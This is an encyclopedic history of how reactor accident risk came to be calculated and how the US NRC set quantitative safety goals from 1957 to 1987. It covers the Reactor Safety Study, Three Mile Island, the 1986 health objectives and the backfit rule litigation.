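# Quantitative Safety Goals in Nuclear Power Regulation

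## How reactor accident risk came to be calculated, 1957–1979

A quantitative safety goal for nuclear power specifies numerically how rare reactor accidents should be. Some goals limit the yearly chance that an accident kills a person living near the plant. Others limit how often a reactor's fuel may suffer severe damage, or how often a plant may release a large amount of radioactive material. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, adopted its goals in 1986, and regulators in Britain, Finland, Japan and several other countries have their own. Applying any of these goals requires estimating the frequency of accidents that have happened only a few times or never. Engineers developed a method for this between the late 1950s and 1979, and much of the later debate about safety goals is about how far to trust it.

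### Fuel, decay heat and dose

A large water-cooled reactor holds about 100 tons of uranium in ceramic pellets inside thin metal tubes. Neutrons split the uranium atoms, releasing heat, and water carries the heat away to make steam for a turbine. The fragments of the split atoms are highly radioactive. According to the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), about 98 percent of the radioactivity stays in the fuel as long as the fuel is kept cool.

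Shutting down a reactor stops fission, but the fragments of the split atoms keep decaying and producing heat. Just after shutdown, this decay heat is about 7 percent of the reactor's previous power, or more than 220 megawatts in a plant that makes 3,200 megawatts of heat. It falls quickly at first and then slowly. If water stops reaching the fuel, decay heat can boil away the remaining water and melt the fuel pellets, at around 5,000 degrees Fahrenheit. Engineers call this core damage, or a core melt if most of the fuel melts. It can begin with a loss-of-coolant accident, in which a pipe breaks or a valve sticks open and the water escapes. It can also begin with a transient, which is any upset, such as a power cut, that requires a shutdown. A transient becomes dangerous if the reactor fails to shut down or if the systems that remove decay heat fail.

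Several barriers separate the radioactive material in the fuel from the public: the fuel pellet, the metal tube around it, the steel cooling circuit, and the containment, a nearly leaktight building around the reactor. Defence in depth is the policy of relying on several independent barriers and measures, so that one failure does not cause a release. But the barriers are not fully independent, because a molten core attacks each of them in turn. It can melt through the concrete floor in half a day to a day, in which case the soil traps most of the radioactive material. A worse outcome is that it generates enough gas to burst the building above ground.

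The harm from escaped radioactive material depends on the dose people receive, which American regulators measure in rem. Several hundred rem in a short time can kill within weeks, and analysts call these early deaths. Smaller doses raise the chance of cancer years later. Regulators assume that this extra chance is proportional to the dose, all the way down to zero. Scientists still dispute this assumption for very low doses, because nobody can observe the effect directly at those levels and the evidence comes mainly from people who received fairly high doses, above all the survivors of the atomic bombs.

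If cancer risk is proportional to dose, the expected number of deaths depends only on the population's total dose. One rem to each of 1,000 people is 1,000 person-rem, and so is a tenth of a rem to each of 10,000 people. At the now common figure of about five fatal cancers per 10,000 person-rem, the expected toll in either group is half a death. A large release can therefore produce thousands of calculated cancer deaths among people whose individual risk barely changes.

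### Bounding accidents instead of estimating them

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power until the mid-1970s, when Congress abolished it and gave its regulatory work to the new NRC. For most of that time, the AEC did not estimate how likely accidents were. Its engineers picked severe but believable accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about each, and required the plant to withstand them. They called the worst of these the maximum credible accident, and later drew up lists of "design basis" accidents. According to the NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, power reactors had run for too short a time, and safety analysis was too crude, for anyone to quantify the probability and consequences of accidents.

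This was a reasonable way to design a plant as long as the list was right. But Solomon and Nelson (1982) complained in *An Evaluation of Alternative Safety Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* that engineers used intuition to separate credible accidents from incredible ones, and that an "incredible" accident could still pose the greater risk if its consequences were large enough.

People wanted to know the probability of a reactor disaster, and they had a figure in mind well before they had a method for calculating it. In *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the NRC's historian, Wellock (2021), traces the figure to 1950, when the AEC's outside safety advisers remarked that they would worry less about the plutonium production reactors at Hanford if someone could show that a disaster was a one-in-a-million event.

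In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated the consequences of a severe reactor accident to help Congress decide how far the government should insure the nuclear industry. Its report, WASH-740, estimated that a sudden loss of coolant, combined with failure of the emergency cooling and the containment, would kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. Based on a poll of experts, the AEC called the probability of such an accident "exceedingly low", around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). It also conceded that nobody knew the real figure or ever would.

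A 1965 update raised the calculated worst case to perhaps 45,000 deaths, because reactors had grown. The AEC also commissioned an estimate of the probability of a major accident. One contractor, working from very little operating data, could conclude only that such an accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation. A second estimate, based partly on data and partly on judgement, put the probability between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶. The two estimates differed by at least five orders of magnitude, and possibly thirteen. The AEC's staff judged them useless, and the AEC did not publish the update.

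The bounding approach was finally undermined in 1966, when reviewers of two large new plants realised that a molten core might have enough energy to escape the steel reactor vessel and then breach the containment. Early reactors had about a tenth of the power, and their decay heat could leak away through the containment's steel walls. Before 1966 the AEC could argue that even the worst accident would do no harm outside the plant. Afterwards, as Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later put it, the nuclear community had to concede that a severe accident was possible and argue that its probability was very low.

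### Farmer's line and the one-in-a-million figure

F. R. Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority made the first well-known proposal for a numerical criterion in 1967. He thought the choice of design basis accidents was arbitrary. He wanted analysts to consider a full range of accidents and plot each one on a graph by its expected frequency and the amount of iodine-131 it would release, in curies (a unit of radioactivity). Iodine-131 was a sensible measure because it escapes easily from hot fuel and collects in the thyroid. Farmer then drew a limit line across the graph, and an accident above the line was too frequent for the size of its release.

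The slope of the line reflects a moral judgement about how to weigh large accidents against small ones. If a release ten times larger must be ten times rarer, one large accident counts as much as ten small ones. Farmer made his line steeper than that for large releases because he believed the public minded one big accident more than many small ones. Beattie (1975) later calculated the highest risk to any individual from a reactor that kept to the line, and suggested that it would be comparatively negligible. One weakness of such a line is that it applies to each accident separately, so an analyst can split an accident into ten variants and lower the frequency of each without making the plant any safer.

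American regulators arrived at their own number through a narrower problem, the failure of a reactor to shut down when an ordinary upset requires it. Such upsets happen about once a year at each plant. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's advisers, estimated that the shutdown system failed about once in a thousand demands, or about once a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. General Electric put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, told his superiors that the company's probabilities were fake. He had good reason to say so, because a single manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor, and General Electric's figure makes sense only if components never fail together from a shared cause.

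This dispute led to WASH-1270, a 1973 report in which the AEC's staff suggested that a serious accident should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. They defined "serious" as a dose above the limits in the siting rules, 25 rem to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid. The limit for any single type of accident was a tenth of that, or one in 10 million. As Wellock points out, nobody could verify such a figure. Showing with 95 percent confidence that an event is rarer than one in 10 million reactor-years takes about 30 million reactor-years without one, or 30,000 years for a fleet of 1,000 reactors, so only calculation could settle the matter.

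### The method of the Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct a calculation of reactor accident risk. Saul Levine of the AEC ran the work from day to day. Some 60 people spent three years and about four million dollars on the Reactor Safety Study, or WASH-1400, which the NRC published in October 1975. Their method is now called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), and practitioners have since refined it a great deal without changing its structure.

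The analyst begins with an initiating event, such as a pipe break. Rasmussen's team sorted breaks by size, from half an inch across to about three feet, because breaks of different sizes require different pumps. The analyst then draws an event tree, which lists, in order, the safety functions the plant needs after the initiating event: shutdown, emergency cooling, removal of heat and radioactive material from the containment, and the containment itself. The tree forks at each function into success and failure. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence, and its frequency is the frequency of the initiating event multiplied by the probability of the branch taken at each fork.

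When a whole system has never failed, analysts estimate its probability of failure with a fault tree, a technique that Bell Labs devised in 1962 for the US missile programme. They start from the system's failure and work backwards to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it, using data on how often pumps, valves, power supplies and people fail. Suppose that emergency cooling has two pumps, either of which is enough, and one valve that both need. Each pump fails to start 3 times in 100. If the pumps fail independently, both fail together 9 times in 10,000 (0.03 × 0.03). The valve sticks 6 times in 1,000. Counting only these failures, the system fails about 7 times in 1,000.

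Both pumps can also fail at once from a single cause, which is called a common-cause failure. For example, a mechanic might have misaligned both on the same afternoon. If this happens 3 times in 1,000, it contributes more than three times as much as independent pump failures and raises the total to about 1 in 100. Common causes are hard to quantify because they are rare and varied, but they can account for most of the calculated failure probability in a plant full of duplicate equipment.

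A small event tree with invented numbers shows how the parts fit together. A pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years. Electric power then fails 1 time in 1,000, and without power the emergency cooling cannot work. With power, the cooling fails 1 time in 100, as in the fault tree. After a core melt, the containment fails 1 time in 10 with power to cool it and 1 time in 2 without.

| After the pipe break | Calculation | Frequency per reactor-year | Outcome |
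|---|---|---|---|
| Power and cooling work | 0.001 × 0.999 × 0.99 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁴ | No core damage |
| Power works, cooling fails, containment holds | 0.001 × 0.999 × 0.01 × 0.9 | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ | Core damage |
| Power works, cooling fails, containment fails | 0.001 × 0.999 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | Core damage and release |
| Power fails, containment holds | 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.5 | 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ | Core damage |
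| Power fails, containment fails | 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.5 | 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ | Core damage and release |

Core damage has a frequency of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, or once in 91,000 reactor-years, and a release about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year. Loss of power causes only a tenth of the core damage but a third of the releases, because it both disables the cooling and weakens the containment. An analyst who treated power and cooling as unrelated would multiply by a further 1 in 100 for cooling failure, and so underestimate the frequency of the loss-of-power sequences by a factor of 100.

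Practitioners now divide the calculation into three levels. Level 1 produces the core damage frequency, the estimated number of accidents per reactor-year that severely damage the fuel. Level 2 models the behavior of the molten fuel and the containment to estimate how much radioactive material escapes, when, and how often. Level 3 combines each release with weather and population data to calculate doses, deaths and costs. Rasmussen's team ran 140,000 combinations of release, weather and exposed population through a computer.

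### One in 20,000

The team estimated the frequency of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. With the 100 reactors they expected by about 1980, that meant a one in 200 chance of a core melt each year. The figure surprised nearly everyone, including Rasmussen. The AEC's leaders had backed the study partly because they hoped it would supersede WASH-740. In 1973, Rasmussen had given them a rough early estimate of one in a million for a core melt with serious health effects.

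The NRC's study supported that estimate in one sense. It put the chance of an accident that kills ten or more people soon afterwards at one in 3 million per reactor-year, and of one that kills a thousand at one in 100 million. The team concluded that most core melts would kill nobody, because the containment would delay and reduce the release. But the study found that a meltdown itself was more likely than one in a million. The main contributors were small leaks, human error and common-cause failures, rather than the catastrophic pipe breaks that the AEC had spent years designing against.

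The executive summary gave a different impression. It compared reactors with fires, air crashes, hurricanes and meteorites, and put the average yearly chance that a reactor accident would kill a given person living within 25 miles of a plant at one in 5 billion. Its comparisons of deaths counted only those soon after an accident, and cancers appeared separately. For an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor-year, the team expected 170 cancers a year, or about 5,000 over thirty years.

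An input such as "the valve sticks 6 times in 1,000" is an estimate that might be several times too high or too low. An analyst therefore gives each input a range of values, with a weight on each value, and carries the ranges through the trees to get a spread of possible core melt frequencies. The median is the middle value, with half the weight on either side. The mean is the average over the whole spread, and a few very high possibilities can pull it well above the median.

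Solomon and Nelson cite a median of 4 × 10⁻⁵ for the study's core melt frequency and an upper bound of 4 × 10⁻⁴, which the analysts were 95 percent confident the true frequency did not exceed. If the uncertainty is lognormal (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), as analysts usually assume, the mean is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, or one in 9,000. If the upper bound had been thirty times the median instead of ten, the mean would have been more than eight times the median. So an analyst who understates the uncertainty will usually understate the mean too.

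### The Lewis review

Critics attacked the study's calculations and the way its staff handled comments on the draft. After Congressman Morris Udall wrote to express misgivings, the NRC set up a review group in 1977 under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The group reported in September 1978. It could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it believed that the error bounds were, in general, "greatly understated". It blamed sparse data, the difficulty of quantifying common-cause failures and some questionable statistics. It was harsher about the executive summary, which left out the uncertainty and was written in what the NRC's own account quotes as "soothing tones".

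Lewis's group still thought that event trees and fault trees, with adequate data, were the best tools available for calculating accident risk, and that WASH-1400 was a substantial advance on everything before it.

The NRC accepted both halves of this verdict. In the policy statement of 18 January 1979 that its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress, the commissioners withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and said they did not regard the study's estimate of overall accident risk as reliable. They also supported wider use of PRA. They told the staff to use the study's probabilities to compare one design or requirement with another, taking the criticisms into account, but never as the principal basis for a regulatory decision. This distinction is sensible because, if the same poor data on valves go into the analysis of two designs, much of the error cancels when an engineer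 compares them, but none does when someone compares the total with a fixed limit such as a safety goal.

### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, the pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island Unit 2, in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down within seconds, as it should have. A relief valve on the cooling circuit opened to reduce pressure and then stuck open, letting water pour out. A misleading control-room light led the operators to believe that the valve had closed. The emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators misread a level gauge, thought the circuit was too full, and cut the flow back. More than two hours passed before anyone closed off the leak, and about half the core melted.

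The containment held. The roughly two million people in the surrounding area received an average of about a thousandth of a rem each. Their collective dose was about 2,000 person-rem, which corresponds to one calculated cancer death, assuming that risk is proportional to dose.

No list of design basis accidents had prepared the operators for this. General Electric had warned in the 1960s, while arguing for looser containment rules, that such lists missed small mishaps that could grow into serious accidents. Rasmussen's team had gone further and found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than large pipe breaks. Wellock credits them with identifying the key weaknesses behind the accident, which is fair for their ranking of dangers but less so for their estimate of the absolute risk. American reactors had by then run for perhaps 400 reactor-years, and at one melt per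 20,000 reactor-years, the expected number of melts in that time is 0.02. One accident cannot refute an estimate, but this one fits the upper end of the range better than the middle.

PRA still gained standing, because the accident had discredited its rival more, and the NRC began to apply the study's findings in its regulations. On 16 May 1979 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), the NRC's statutory committee of outside experts, recommended that the NRC consider quantitative safety goals. According to the NRC's history, the committee admitted that risk was hard to quantify and that decisions would often rest on engineering judgement, but thought that numbers would provide a standard for that judgement. President Carter's commission on the accident and the NRC's own special inquiry both told the agency to state more clearly how safe a reactor had to be. The NRC replied that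 it was ready to write an explicit safety policy, including how much weight cost should have against safety.

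## The NRC safety goal policy, 1979–1986

In 1976, answering questions from Congress, the ACRS proposed an interim limit of one serious accident per million reactor-years. It defined "serious" as about as harmful as the crash of a mid-sized airliner. In a May 1979 letter, the committee asked for a set of quantitative safety goals. Solomon and Nelson record that it also wanted Congress to comment on whether such goals were suitable. The NRC's five commissioners (the Commission) replied in June by inviting the committee to develop the idea. The agency's action plan after Three Mile Island made it a formal task. According to the NRC's *Task V.A*, the task was to produce numerical goals if they proved workable, and it took until August 1986.

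### The advisory committee's trial goals

The ACRS sent the Commission a trial set of goals on 31 October 1980. According to the NRC's history, each limit on risk had an upper number, above which a plant would be unacceptable, and a lower number, which was the goal.

The committee first defined several "hazard states", or stages of worsening damage inside the reactor, and limited how often each could occur. The goal for a large-scale fuel melt was one in 10,000 per reactor-year. The committee doubted that anyone could show convincingly that a plant did much better than that, because the risks from earthquakes, sabotage and multiple failures were so hard to calculate. It therefore set a separate limit on the chance of a large release if a melt occurred, so that a designer could not make up for a weak containment by claiming that melts were extremely rare.

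The committee next set limits on the risk to the people living closest to the plant. These limits were well below the total of all other risks at any age, and below the risk from the main competing source of electricity. The committee made the limits for early death five times stricter than those for a cancer death many years later.

The committee used coal as the benchmark for risk to society as a whole. It estimated that pollution from a coal plant killed between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, which is a little more than a 1,000-megawatt plant can generate in a year. It proposed that a nuclear plant should cause no more than 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same output, with a goal of fewer than two. The limit and goal for early deaths were again one-fifth as high.

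The committee also gave extra weight to large accidents, as Farmer had done with his limit line. It raised the number of early deaths in an accident to the power of 1.2 and called the result "equivalent" deaths. One death counts as one, but 100 deaths count as about 250, and 1,000 count as about 4,000. Solomon and Nelson objected that if an analyst has already included the indirect harms of a large accident, such as evacuation and lost jobs, the extra weight counts them twice. Their objection holds only if the analysis does include those harms. The committee discussed the loss of farmland and aquifers but proposed no limit for it.

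Finally, a plant that met all the limits would still have to become safer if it could do so cheaply enough, a principle known as keeping risk "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. The committee suggested spending up to $1 million to avert a delayed cancer death and $5 million to avert an equivalent early death. Under this rule, removing a one-in-a-million yearly chance of an accident with 1,000 early deaths would be worth about $20,000 a year. The committee would also have required plants to spend up to $2 for every dollar of expected economic damage avoided, partly because some damage was impossible to price.

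### Rival proposals

The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, published a proposal in May 1981. It would have limited the most exposed person's risk of death to one in 100,000 a year, and expected deaths in the population to 0.1 a year for each 1,000 megawatts of capacity. The population limit was more than ten times stricter than the ACRS's goal for delayed cancers. The Forum's spending standard was less generous, at $100 per person-rem averted. The Forum equated this with $1 million per life saved, which assumes one death per 10,000 person-rem. At the now common estimate of five deaths per 10,000 person-rem, $100 per person-rem works out to $200,000 per life saved.

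The Forum agreed with the ACRS on a frequency of one in 10,000 per reactor-year for serious core damage, but for a different reason. It wanted accidents as bad as Three Mile Island to happen no more than once in several decades across the whole fleet. It opposed making any of its numbers a licence condition for an individual plant.

Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, thought that plant owners would provide much of the necessary safety out of self-interest. A core melt ruins the owner's investment even if it harms nobody outside, so an owner may want a safer plant than the public would insist on. Regulators would still have to require remote siting and containment, which protect the public but not the plant, and check that owners acted in their own financial interest. Starr suggested an upper bound of one death per 10,000 people a year, similar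 to the risks of everyday life. His design target was about a hundredth of the smallest natural risk. The NRC's history gives this target as both 10⁻⁸ and 0.1 deaths per million people, which differ by a factor of ten, but both are at least a thousand times below his upper bound.

General Atomic, a reactor company, based its limits on the expected length of the American nuclear programme. Its analysts, Joksimovic and O'Donnell, reasoned that an accident with a frequency of one in 10,000 per reactor-year had about an even chance of happening during the programme, so plants should survive it without injuring anyone. For accidents with frequencies down to one in 100,000, they proposed measures to limit the harm, and for those down to one in a million, they proposed research. Anything rarer was 99 percent certain not to happen during the programme. These percentages imply a programme of roughly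 7,000 to 10,000 reactor-years, and a longer one would need stricter limits.

The company also drew two alternative limit lines for harm to society. At a frequency of one in 10,000 per reactor-year, one line allowed an accident to cause 100 eventual cancer deaths, and the other allowed 0.1. The difference between them was a matter of policy that could not be settled by engineering.

Solomon and Nelson also found, in some 90 proposed criteria, that proposals with equally plausible justifications differed by orders of magnitude, and that identical numbers sometimes rested on different arguments. None of the criteria dealt adequately with uncertain data. Solomon and Nelson then suggested their own ranges, including a core melt frequency between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 per reactor-year. They had grouped the criteria they liked best and discarded the outliers, a basis they admitted was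 "simple and highly subjective".

### From the workshops to the trial policy

The NRC held two workshops in 1981 for people from industry, universities and public interest groups. The first, at Palo Alto in April, discussed general questions, including ethical and political ones. The second, at Harpers Ferry in July, examined a sample statement of goals. The Commission published a draft policy for comment in February 1982 and adopted a revised version in March 1983 for a two-year evaluation. It issued the final policy in August 1986.

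| | 1982 draft | 1983 trial version | 1986 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early death | 0.1 percent of other accident risk, within 1 mile | Same | Same |
| Cancer death | 0.1 percent of other cancer risk, within 50 miles | Same | Same ratio, within 10 miles |
| Large-scale core melt | Less than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | Same, but subordinate to the health limits | No number |
| Cost test | $1,000 per person-rem, for improvements beyond the limits | $1,000 per person-rem, mainly for plants that miss a limit | None |
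| ALARA | Part of the goal for society | Dropped | Absent |
| Large release | No number | No number | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 per reactor-year, for the staff to study |

The biggest change between 1982 and 1983 was the removal of ALARA. Under the 1982 draft, the NRC would still weigh any further improvement against its cost after a plant met the limits. Under the 1983 version, the staff were to stop the cost-benefit analysis once a plant met every objective, so meeting the goals now meant that a plant was safe enough.

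The NRC's *Revised Safety Goal Policy Statement* (1983), a marked-up draft of 7 January, records some of the commissioners' last edits. These edits made the core melt objective subordinate to the health objectives and made the $1,000 test only one consideration in a decision. The $1,000 figure came from the control of routine emissions, and the NRC had not used it for accidents before. The commissioners also wrote "We are discussing acceptable risks, not acceptable deaths" in a passage on what a limit on deaths means.

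The commissioners kept the goals out of licensing during the evaluation, and nobody could litigate them in the NRC's hearings. The reason given in the January draft was that risk estimates were complex and very uncertain, which made it doubtful that anyone could verify that a particular plant met a numerical limit. The staff could still use the goals to examine regulations and set research priorities, where an error about one plant mattered less.

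For the evaluation, the staff checked whether the goals would have led to the same results as several past decisions about reactors in general. Mostly they would have, but the answer depended on how the staff applied the goals, treated uncertainty, and weighed matters the goals left out. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that the goals worked, since a flexible enough reading could have justified many of the same decisions.

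By early 1986 the NRC staff wanted to remove the two health limits as separate statements in the policy. The ACRS objected, and the Commission kept them. The ACRS had also asked in 1985 for more emphasis on a mean core-melt frequency of one in 10,000, but the final policy did not include that figure.

### The goals and the health objectives

The Commission approved the policy in June 1986, about two months after the explosion at Chernobyl. It contains two qualitative goals:

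- Individual members of the public should have enough protection from the consequences of plant operation that they "bear no significant additional risk to life and health".
- The risks to society from plant operation should be "comparable to or less than" those of other viable ways to generate electricity, and must not amount to "a significant addition to other societal risks".

Two numerical limits, now known as the quantitative health objectives (QHOs), measure whether a plant meets these goals:

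- For an average individual in the vicinity of a plant, the risk of prompt death from reactor accidents should not exceed 0.1 percent of the total risk of prompt death from other accidents to which Americans are generally exposed. The vicinity is the area within 1 mile of the site boundary.
- For the population in the area near a plant, the risk of cancer death from its operation should not exceed 0.1 percent of the total cancer death risk from all other causes. The population consists of those living within 10 miles of the plant.

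Analysts convert these percentages into working values using American death rates. About 5 people in 10,000 died in accidents each year, and 0.1 percent of that is 5 in 10 million. About 2 in 1,000 died of cancer each year, and the same percentage of that is 2 in a million. In a town of 10,000 people, ordinary accidents would kill about five people a year and cancer about 20. The QHOs would allow a nearby plant to add, on average, one accidental death every 200 years and one cancer death every 50 years.

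Both limits apply to average risk. Under the January 1983 draft, an analyst adds up the estimated risks of everyone living within a mile of the plant and divides by the number of people. Someone living downwind at the plant fence can therefore face a risk above the limit even when the average is below it. The ACRS's 1980 goals had instead limited the risk to the most exposed person.

Many sites have nobody living within a mile. Under the 1983 version, analysts were to start measuring from the nearest resident, so a plant got credit for being remote. In 1986 the Commission told them to assume that someone lived 1 mile away, which removed some of that credit and made the result depend more on the plant itself.

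Thinking about individual risk also led the Commission to cut the cancer radius from 50 miles to 10. The ACRS and a group of senior staff pointed out in 1985 that the cancer limit, despite its wording, was a limit on individual risk, because the number of people affected made no difference to it. A 50-mile circle was a poor choice for such a limit because it has 25 times the area of a 10-mile circle, and the many distant people with small doses would pull the average down. According to the January 1983 draft, a plant that met the early-death limit would generally be well below the cancer limit at 50 miles. The ACRS also suggested considering a radius of 1 mile, which it credited to a Mr Denton. The Commission chose 10 on the grounds that most of the significant exposure would occur within that distance. The smaller circle made the limit stricter but left everyone beyond 10 miles out of the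 calculation.

The Commission told analysts to compare their mean estimates with the QHOs. The ACRS had wanted this in 1980, because a mean reflects some of the uncertainty. Using the mean instead of the median can change whether a plant passes. The Reactor Safety Study's median core melt frequency was 4 in 100,000, below one in 10,000, but the corresponding mean is slightly above it. The commissioners added that analysts still had to examine the uncertainty behind the mean, especially where there was too little experience of severe accidents to know how molten fuel and containments would behave.

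### What the Commission left out

The final policy has no numerical limit on core melts. Instead, the Commission said it aimed to provide "reasonable assurance" that no severe core damage accident would happen at an American plant. This aim is more demanding than the number it replaced, one core melt per 10,000 reactor-years. At that frequency, 100 reactors running for 30 years would have about a one in four chance of at least one core melt, which would have been hard to reconcile with the Commission's stated aim.

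The NRC also dropped the $1,000 test from the policy. The ACRS had warned in 1985 and 1986 that cost-benefit analysis might come to dominate safety decisions. Cost remained a factor in those decisions because of a separate NRC rule on when the agency could impose new requirements on existing plants.

From the 1983 version onwards, the goals excluded sabotage. The NRC said it had no basis for measuring the risk, though it intended to keep that risk very low. The risk is hard to measure because a saboteur would choose the combination of failures that does the most damage, and past equipment failures are little help in estimating how often someone will try. But leaving sabotage out means that a plant can meet both QHOs while its total risk remains unknown. In 1980, the ACRS had cited sabotage as one reason to require a good containment however rare core melts appeared to be.

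### Testing the 0.1 percent

The Commission argued mainly that 0.1 percent was low enough for people living or working near a plant to have "no special concern". It added that a risk above 0.1 percent would not necessarily be significant, so it did not claim that this was the point at which a risk starts to matter.

The argument is fairly good for an individual, because an extra risk of 5 in 10 million is tiny compared with the risks a person already runs, and few people would move house to avoid it. It is weaker as a general principle, because if society gave the same allowance to 1,000 hazards, they would together double everyone's risk of accidental death.

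The January 1983 draft also justified the goal on the grounds that the added cancers would be a small fraction of the normal year-to-year variation. Suppose a million people live within 50 miles of a plant. About 2,000 of them die of cancer each year, and chance alone would typically move that total up or down by about 45. The goal would allow the plant to add two deaths a year. Nobody could detect two extra deaths in those statistics, but that does not make them insignificant. The deaths also would not occur at a steady rate of two a year. A single accident every 1,000 years that eventually killed 2,000 people could produce the same average.

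Working backwards from the QHOs shows how often they permit a large release. Suppose a release gives people within 10 miles an average dose of 10 rem. At five cancer deaths per 10,000 person-rem, this raises their average chance of dying of cancer by half a percentage point. Dividing the cancer objective's limit of 2 in a million per year by half a percent gives a permitted frequency of 4 in 10,000 per reactor-year, or once every 2,500 years. A fleet of 100 such plants would have a release like this every 25 years on average, while every plant met the cancer objective. The abandoned core melt limit would have allowed such releases at most a quarter as often, even if every melt had caused one.

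The early-death objective is harder to meet if an accident is severe enough to kill people quickly. It would allow an accident that killed 1 in 20 people within a mile no more than once in 100,000 reactor-years. It sets no limit on accidents that kill nobody quickly.

### Asselstine, Bernthal and the plant in Central Park

Two commissioners supported the policy but attached separate views. One of them, James Asselstine, proposed that fewer than 1 in 100 severe core damage accidents should lead to a containment failure. The Commission preferred a guideline that a large release should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, and asked the staff to study it. The two proposals are roughly equivalent if core melts happen once in 10,000 reactor-years, but only the guideline would let a plant with a poor containment pass because its core was estimated to melt very rarely. Asselstine's argument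 looks better in hindsight, because the staff never made the guideline work. According to the NRC (1998), the staff concluded that it would be significantly stricter than the QHOs, and the Commission ended the effort in June 1993.

Calculating either QHO requires estimating how much radioactive material gets out of the containment. Any objection that containment behaviour in a core melt was too uncertain for a numerical limit therefore also applies to the limits the Commission adopted.

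Asselstine also wanted stricter goals for future plants. He thought the Commission had based its goals partly on what existing reactors could already achieve, and that engineers could do better with a new design. The Commission had said in a 1985 policy on severe accidents that it expected new designs to be safer than old ones, but it did not set a separate numerical goal for them.

Frederick Bernthal criticised the QHOs themselves because he considered 0.1 percent arbitrary. His view seems right, given how widely the earlier proposals had varied. The Commission showed that 0.1 percent is small, but its argument would have supported 0.05 or 0.2 percent about as well.

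His other, more serious objection was that the QHOs take no account of how many people live near a plant, so a reactor in Manhattan's Central Park could pass. Both limits are averages per person, not totals. If two identical plants exactly meet the cancer objective, but one has 2,000 people within 10 miles and the other has 2 million, the expected toll is one death every 250 years at the first and four deaths every year at the second. Readers could easily miss this distinction. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986), a column of news briefs, described the cancer objective as a limit on the number of deaths.

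Several earlier proposals would have distinguished between the two plants. The ACRS and the Atomic Industrial Forum had both proposed limits on total deaths per unit of electricity or generating capacity. The $1,000 test also depended on population, because the same release produces more person-rem in a city and so justifies buying more safety equipment there. When the Commission dropped that test in 1986, it removed the last number in the policy that depended on how many people an accident would harm, and the goal for society remained only in words.

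The Commission answered that the goals did not replace its regulations, which emphasised building plants in less populated areas. The siting rules would therefore have to keep a reactor out of Central Park, because the QHOs do not limit how many people can live near a plant.

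## Adequate protection, the backfit rule and the price of averted radiation dose, from 1985

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 binds plant owners, unlike the safety goals of 1986, which are a policy. The Act requires the NRC to ensure that every reactor provides "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public", but does not define the term or put a number on it.

Reactors run for decades, while engineers find weaknesses in old designs and invent better equipment. The NRC then has to decide whether to require changes, called backfits, at plants it has already approved. Between 1985 and 1989, the NRC and a federal court worked out which backfits an owner must make at any cost and which it must make only if they are worth the money. The safety goals came to matter mainly for the second kind.

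### The 1985 rule

The first backfit rule, from 1970, allowed the regulator to order a change that would give "substantial, additional protection". At the end of the 1970s, President Carter's commission on Three Mile Island complained that the rule had not made the NRC look systematically at whether older plants needed improving. But in 1985 the chairman of an NRC task force on regulatory reform complained that backfits had cost consumers billions of dollars and might sometimes have made plants less safe. The GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, found that people disagreed about what counted as a backfit. It wanted a designated NRC official to impose each one, based on a documented analysis.

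The NRC's new rule of September 1985 kept the requirement that a backfit substantially increase protection, and added that the increase had to justify the cost. The staff had to analyse nine factors for each proposal, including the change in risk to the public, the radiation dose to workers, the cost of shutting the plant down to do the work, and the possibility that a more complicated plant would be harder to run safely. The two tests did not apply if a plant did not meet an existing requirement or posed an "undue risk", the NRC's usual phrase for a failure to provide adequate protection.

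Cost could still affect decisions about adequate protection, although these exceptions seemed to rule that out. In its published explanation, the NRC said the exceptions did not cover new interpretations of undue risk. For example, if the agency had learned that earthquakes near some plants could be stronger than it had thought, it might have considered requiring stronger supports for the emergency pumps. Under the 1985 rule, it would first have asked whether the stricter minimum was worth its cost. It would have enforced the new minimum regardless of cost only after adopting it.

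### The two tiers

The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group that had long criticised the NRC, sued, arguing that the Act never allowed the agency to consider cost in a backfit decision. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected that argument but struck down the rule.

Judge Mikva, writing for the court, found that the Act sets two levels of protection. Section 182(a) requires the NRC to ensure adequate protection, and the agency may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires or when it enforces that standard at a particular plant. Section 161 allows but does not oblige the NRC to require more. Because the NRC is free to require nothing more, it can also require only those additional measures that pass a strict cost-benefit test. The 1985 rule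 failed because the NRC's own explanation of it included cost in the definition of adequate protection.

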